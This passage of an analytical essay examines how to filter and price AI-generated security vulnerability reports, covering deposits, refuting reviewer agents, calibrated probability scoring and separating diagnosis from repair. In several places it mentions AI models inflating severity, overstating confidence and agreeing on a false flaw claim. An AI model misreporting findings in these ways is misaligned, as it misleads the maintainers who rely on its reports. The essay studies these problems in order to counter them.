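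The rules were much stricter about explanations. A team could earn extra points by bundling a proof with the patch that fixed the same flaw, but a wrong pairing lost as many points as a correct one earned. If we ignore the multiplier, a team could expect to gain from submitting a pairing only if it was more likely right than wrong. Systems also had to judge warnings that the organisers sent them, and they earned the same for correctly rejecting a false warning as for confirming a true one, whereas most bounties pay only for confirming problems.

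A bounty could reach a similar threshold with a refundable deposit. Suppose a report takes $5 of effort and earns $1,100 if it is valid, as in curl's case. Without a deposit, a 0.45% chance of success is enough to make reporting worthwhile. With a $100 deposit that the reporter forfeits if the report fails, the threshold rises to 8.75% ($105 / $1,200). Raising it to 33% would take a deposit of roughly $535.

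Deposits exclude honest people who can't afford them, and they discourage reports of uncertain but dangerous flaws. They also give a project that keeps forfeited deposits a reason to reject valid reports. A neutral body could hold the deposits, or a project could refund them for any report that showed a genuine attempt to verify the problem. The second option would stop penalising honest mistakes, but someone would have to judge whether the attempt was genuine.

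### Reviewers told to refute

Projects can also have models check reports before a person reads them. Agarwal's procedure gives each suspected flaw to several agents. Some argue that the flaw is real, and others are instructed to disprove it. The agents trying to disprove it see only the claim, so that the first agents' reasoning doesn't sway them. Claims that survive go to a larger group, then through a practical test, and finally to a model from a different company.

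Over 31 days and seven targets, the procedure rejected about 79% of roughly 171 suspected flaws. Agarwal assigned these rejections to stages afterward because the method was still changing. The settled version rejected 25 of 30 suspected flaws in two later searches. The campaign led to four CVE entries and cost about $250 in subscription fees, not counting Agarwal's time.

A filter that rejected claims at random could have the same high rejection rate, so the rate doesn't show that the procedure works. The CVE entries are better evidence that some of the surviving claims were true. The reviewers also lowered the severity score in eight of nine cases. This is consistent with models inflating severity, but the reviewers were agents told to attack the claims and had little reason to raise a score, so it is a weak test of bias.

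Agreement among the agents proved unreliable. In an early search of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, Agarwal deployed more than 80 agents, which endorsed a supposed weakness that would let an attacker learn secrets by sending altered messages and watching how the program reacted. (Agarwal attributes the endorsement to all 80 or more in the introduction and conclusion, but mentions ten dedicated reviewers in the abstract and detailed account.) A fresh copy of the model compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. In the two that used a wrong key, the program returned the same values, so the attacker would have learned nothing.

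All the reviewers had made the same false assumption about what happens when an altered message looks valid by chance. If ten reviewers each endorsed a false claim 30% of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would do so about six times in a million. These reviewers' errors were evidently not independent. Agarwal cites research finding that two language models agree about 60% of the time when both are wrong. Adding copies of one model therefore provides much less assurance than adding the same number of independent reviewers would.

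After this failure, Agarwal made a practical test part of the procedure. The review by a different company's model accounted for only about 3% of all rejections, but those false claims had survived the earlier stages. It also found errors in three of 19 proposed repairs that the first company's models had approved. One operator ran the whole campaign and never tested it with individual stages removed, so each stage's contribution is unclear.

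### Rewarding accurate probabilities

The remedies so far act on a report after a model has produced it. Training could instead reward the model for stating how likely a finding is to be true. Suppose it states a probability q, and someone then verifies the finding. Let y be 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it isn't. Training can subtract a penalty of

(q − y)²

If the true probability is p and the stated probability is q, the average penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. A finding with a 27% chance of being right incurs an average penalty of 0.20 if it is reported with 27% confidence, and about three times that, 0.59, if the same finding is reported with 90% confidence.

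Training a model to report probabilities would encourage exaggeration if the penalty were the plain distance |q − y| between the stated probability q and the outcome y (1 or 0). A model that is 70% sure would get its lowest average penalty, 0.30, by claiming certainty, compared with 0.42 for reporting 70%. Shao, Luo and colleagues used a plain distance to train scores for mathematical proofs, where the model had to match an expert's grade rather than report a probability.

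Probabilities that are accurate in training can be inaccurate in use. The detector described earlier catches 90% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If half of the training functions are flawed, 95% of its warnings are correct, and it learns to attach a probability of 95% to them. In a real project where 2% of functions are flawed, only 27% of its warnings are correct. The developer has to train on a realistic mix of flawed and sound functions or adjust the probabilities for each project.

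A model's probabilities can also be accurate without being useful. If 2% of functions are flawed, a model that assigns every function a 2% probability is right on average but doesn't help anyone find a flaw. Readers therefore need to know both whether a model's probabilities are right and how well it separates real flaws from false ones.

For severity, a model could give a probability for each grade, such as 30% low, 60% medium and 10% high. This would show a maintainer that the model was unsure, which a single label would hide. Training a model to do this would require expert grades for a random sample of findings, including those the model rated minor. If experts checked only the findings it rated severe, the model would learn to lower its ratings whether or not they were too high on average.

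### Separating diagnosis from repair

A company that sells both scans and repairs can profit from a false diagnosis. Financial firms have a similar conflict of interest when their analysts recommend shares in companies that also pay the firm for banking services. Regulators can require a "Chinese wall" between the two businesses. Kartik and colleagues explain why a firm might not set one up voluntarily. If all investors understood the conflict, biased advice would deceive nobody, and the firm would gain by removing the conflict and becoming more credible. But if some investors are credulous, the firm can profit from misleading them. A mandatory wall protects those investors and leaves the informed ones no worse off.

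A buyer of security scans could apply the same idea by hiring one company to find flaws and another to fix them, as long as the first company's pay doesn't depend on how many it finds. The drawback is that the company that finds a flaw is often well placed to fix it. Linus Torvalds has asked people who find Linux bugs with AI to "create a patch too". Some of the patches that came with the OSS Scanner reports were almost exactly right, although curl's maintainers more often had to work out the fix themselves.

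The AI Cyber Challenge suggests a compromise. It paid three times as much for a patch as for a proof, so the same system had an incentive to do both. But the organisers decided whether a patch worked, and they tested it against crashes that other teams had found as well as their own. A company could similarly buy scans and repairs from one vendor if someone else confirms that the flaw existed before the repair.

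### Filters that reject real flaws

Each of these measures can also block true reports. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected a report of a flaw in lcms2, an image colour management library. They argued that triggering it would take a file of at least 174 megabytes, which no attacker could plausibly deliver. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack work, found a 4.8-kilobyte trigger, and the flaw later received a CVE entry. Agarwal did not measure how many other real flaws the procedure rejected, and the procedure relied on a person to catch these mistakes.

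Curl faces a milder version of this risk because it has raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg's reason is that an advisory makes work for everyone who runs curl, even if the flaw harms no one. The maintainers fix bugs whatever they call them, so a wrong grade does less damage than a discarded report, but it can still delay the fix for users who install only security updates.

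A stricter filter can improve precision and still leave a project worse off. Suppose 20 of 100 reports describe real flaws, reading each report costs $100, and missing a real flaw costs $2,000.

| | Real reports kept | False reports kept | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 80 | 20% | $10,000 |
| Moderate filter | 18 | 8 | 69% | $6,600 |
| Strict filter | 12 | 4 | 75% | $17,600 |

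The strict filter has the highest precision but does the most harm, because it discards eight real flaws. A project that looks only at the reports it keeps would choose this filter and never learn that it had missed those flaws.

Agarwal suggests telling a new agent to confirm the claims that were unanimously rejected, but has not tested this. A person could also recheck a random sample of the rejected reports. If they rechecked 30 of the roughly 135 that Agarwal's procedure rejected and found no real flaws, up to about one in ten of the rejections could still be mistaken. Ruling out an error rate above 3% would take a sample of about 100, so a small project might need months to collect enough rejected reports.
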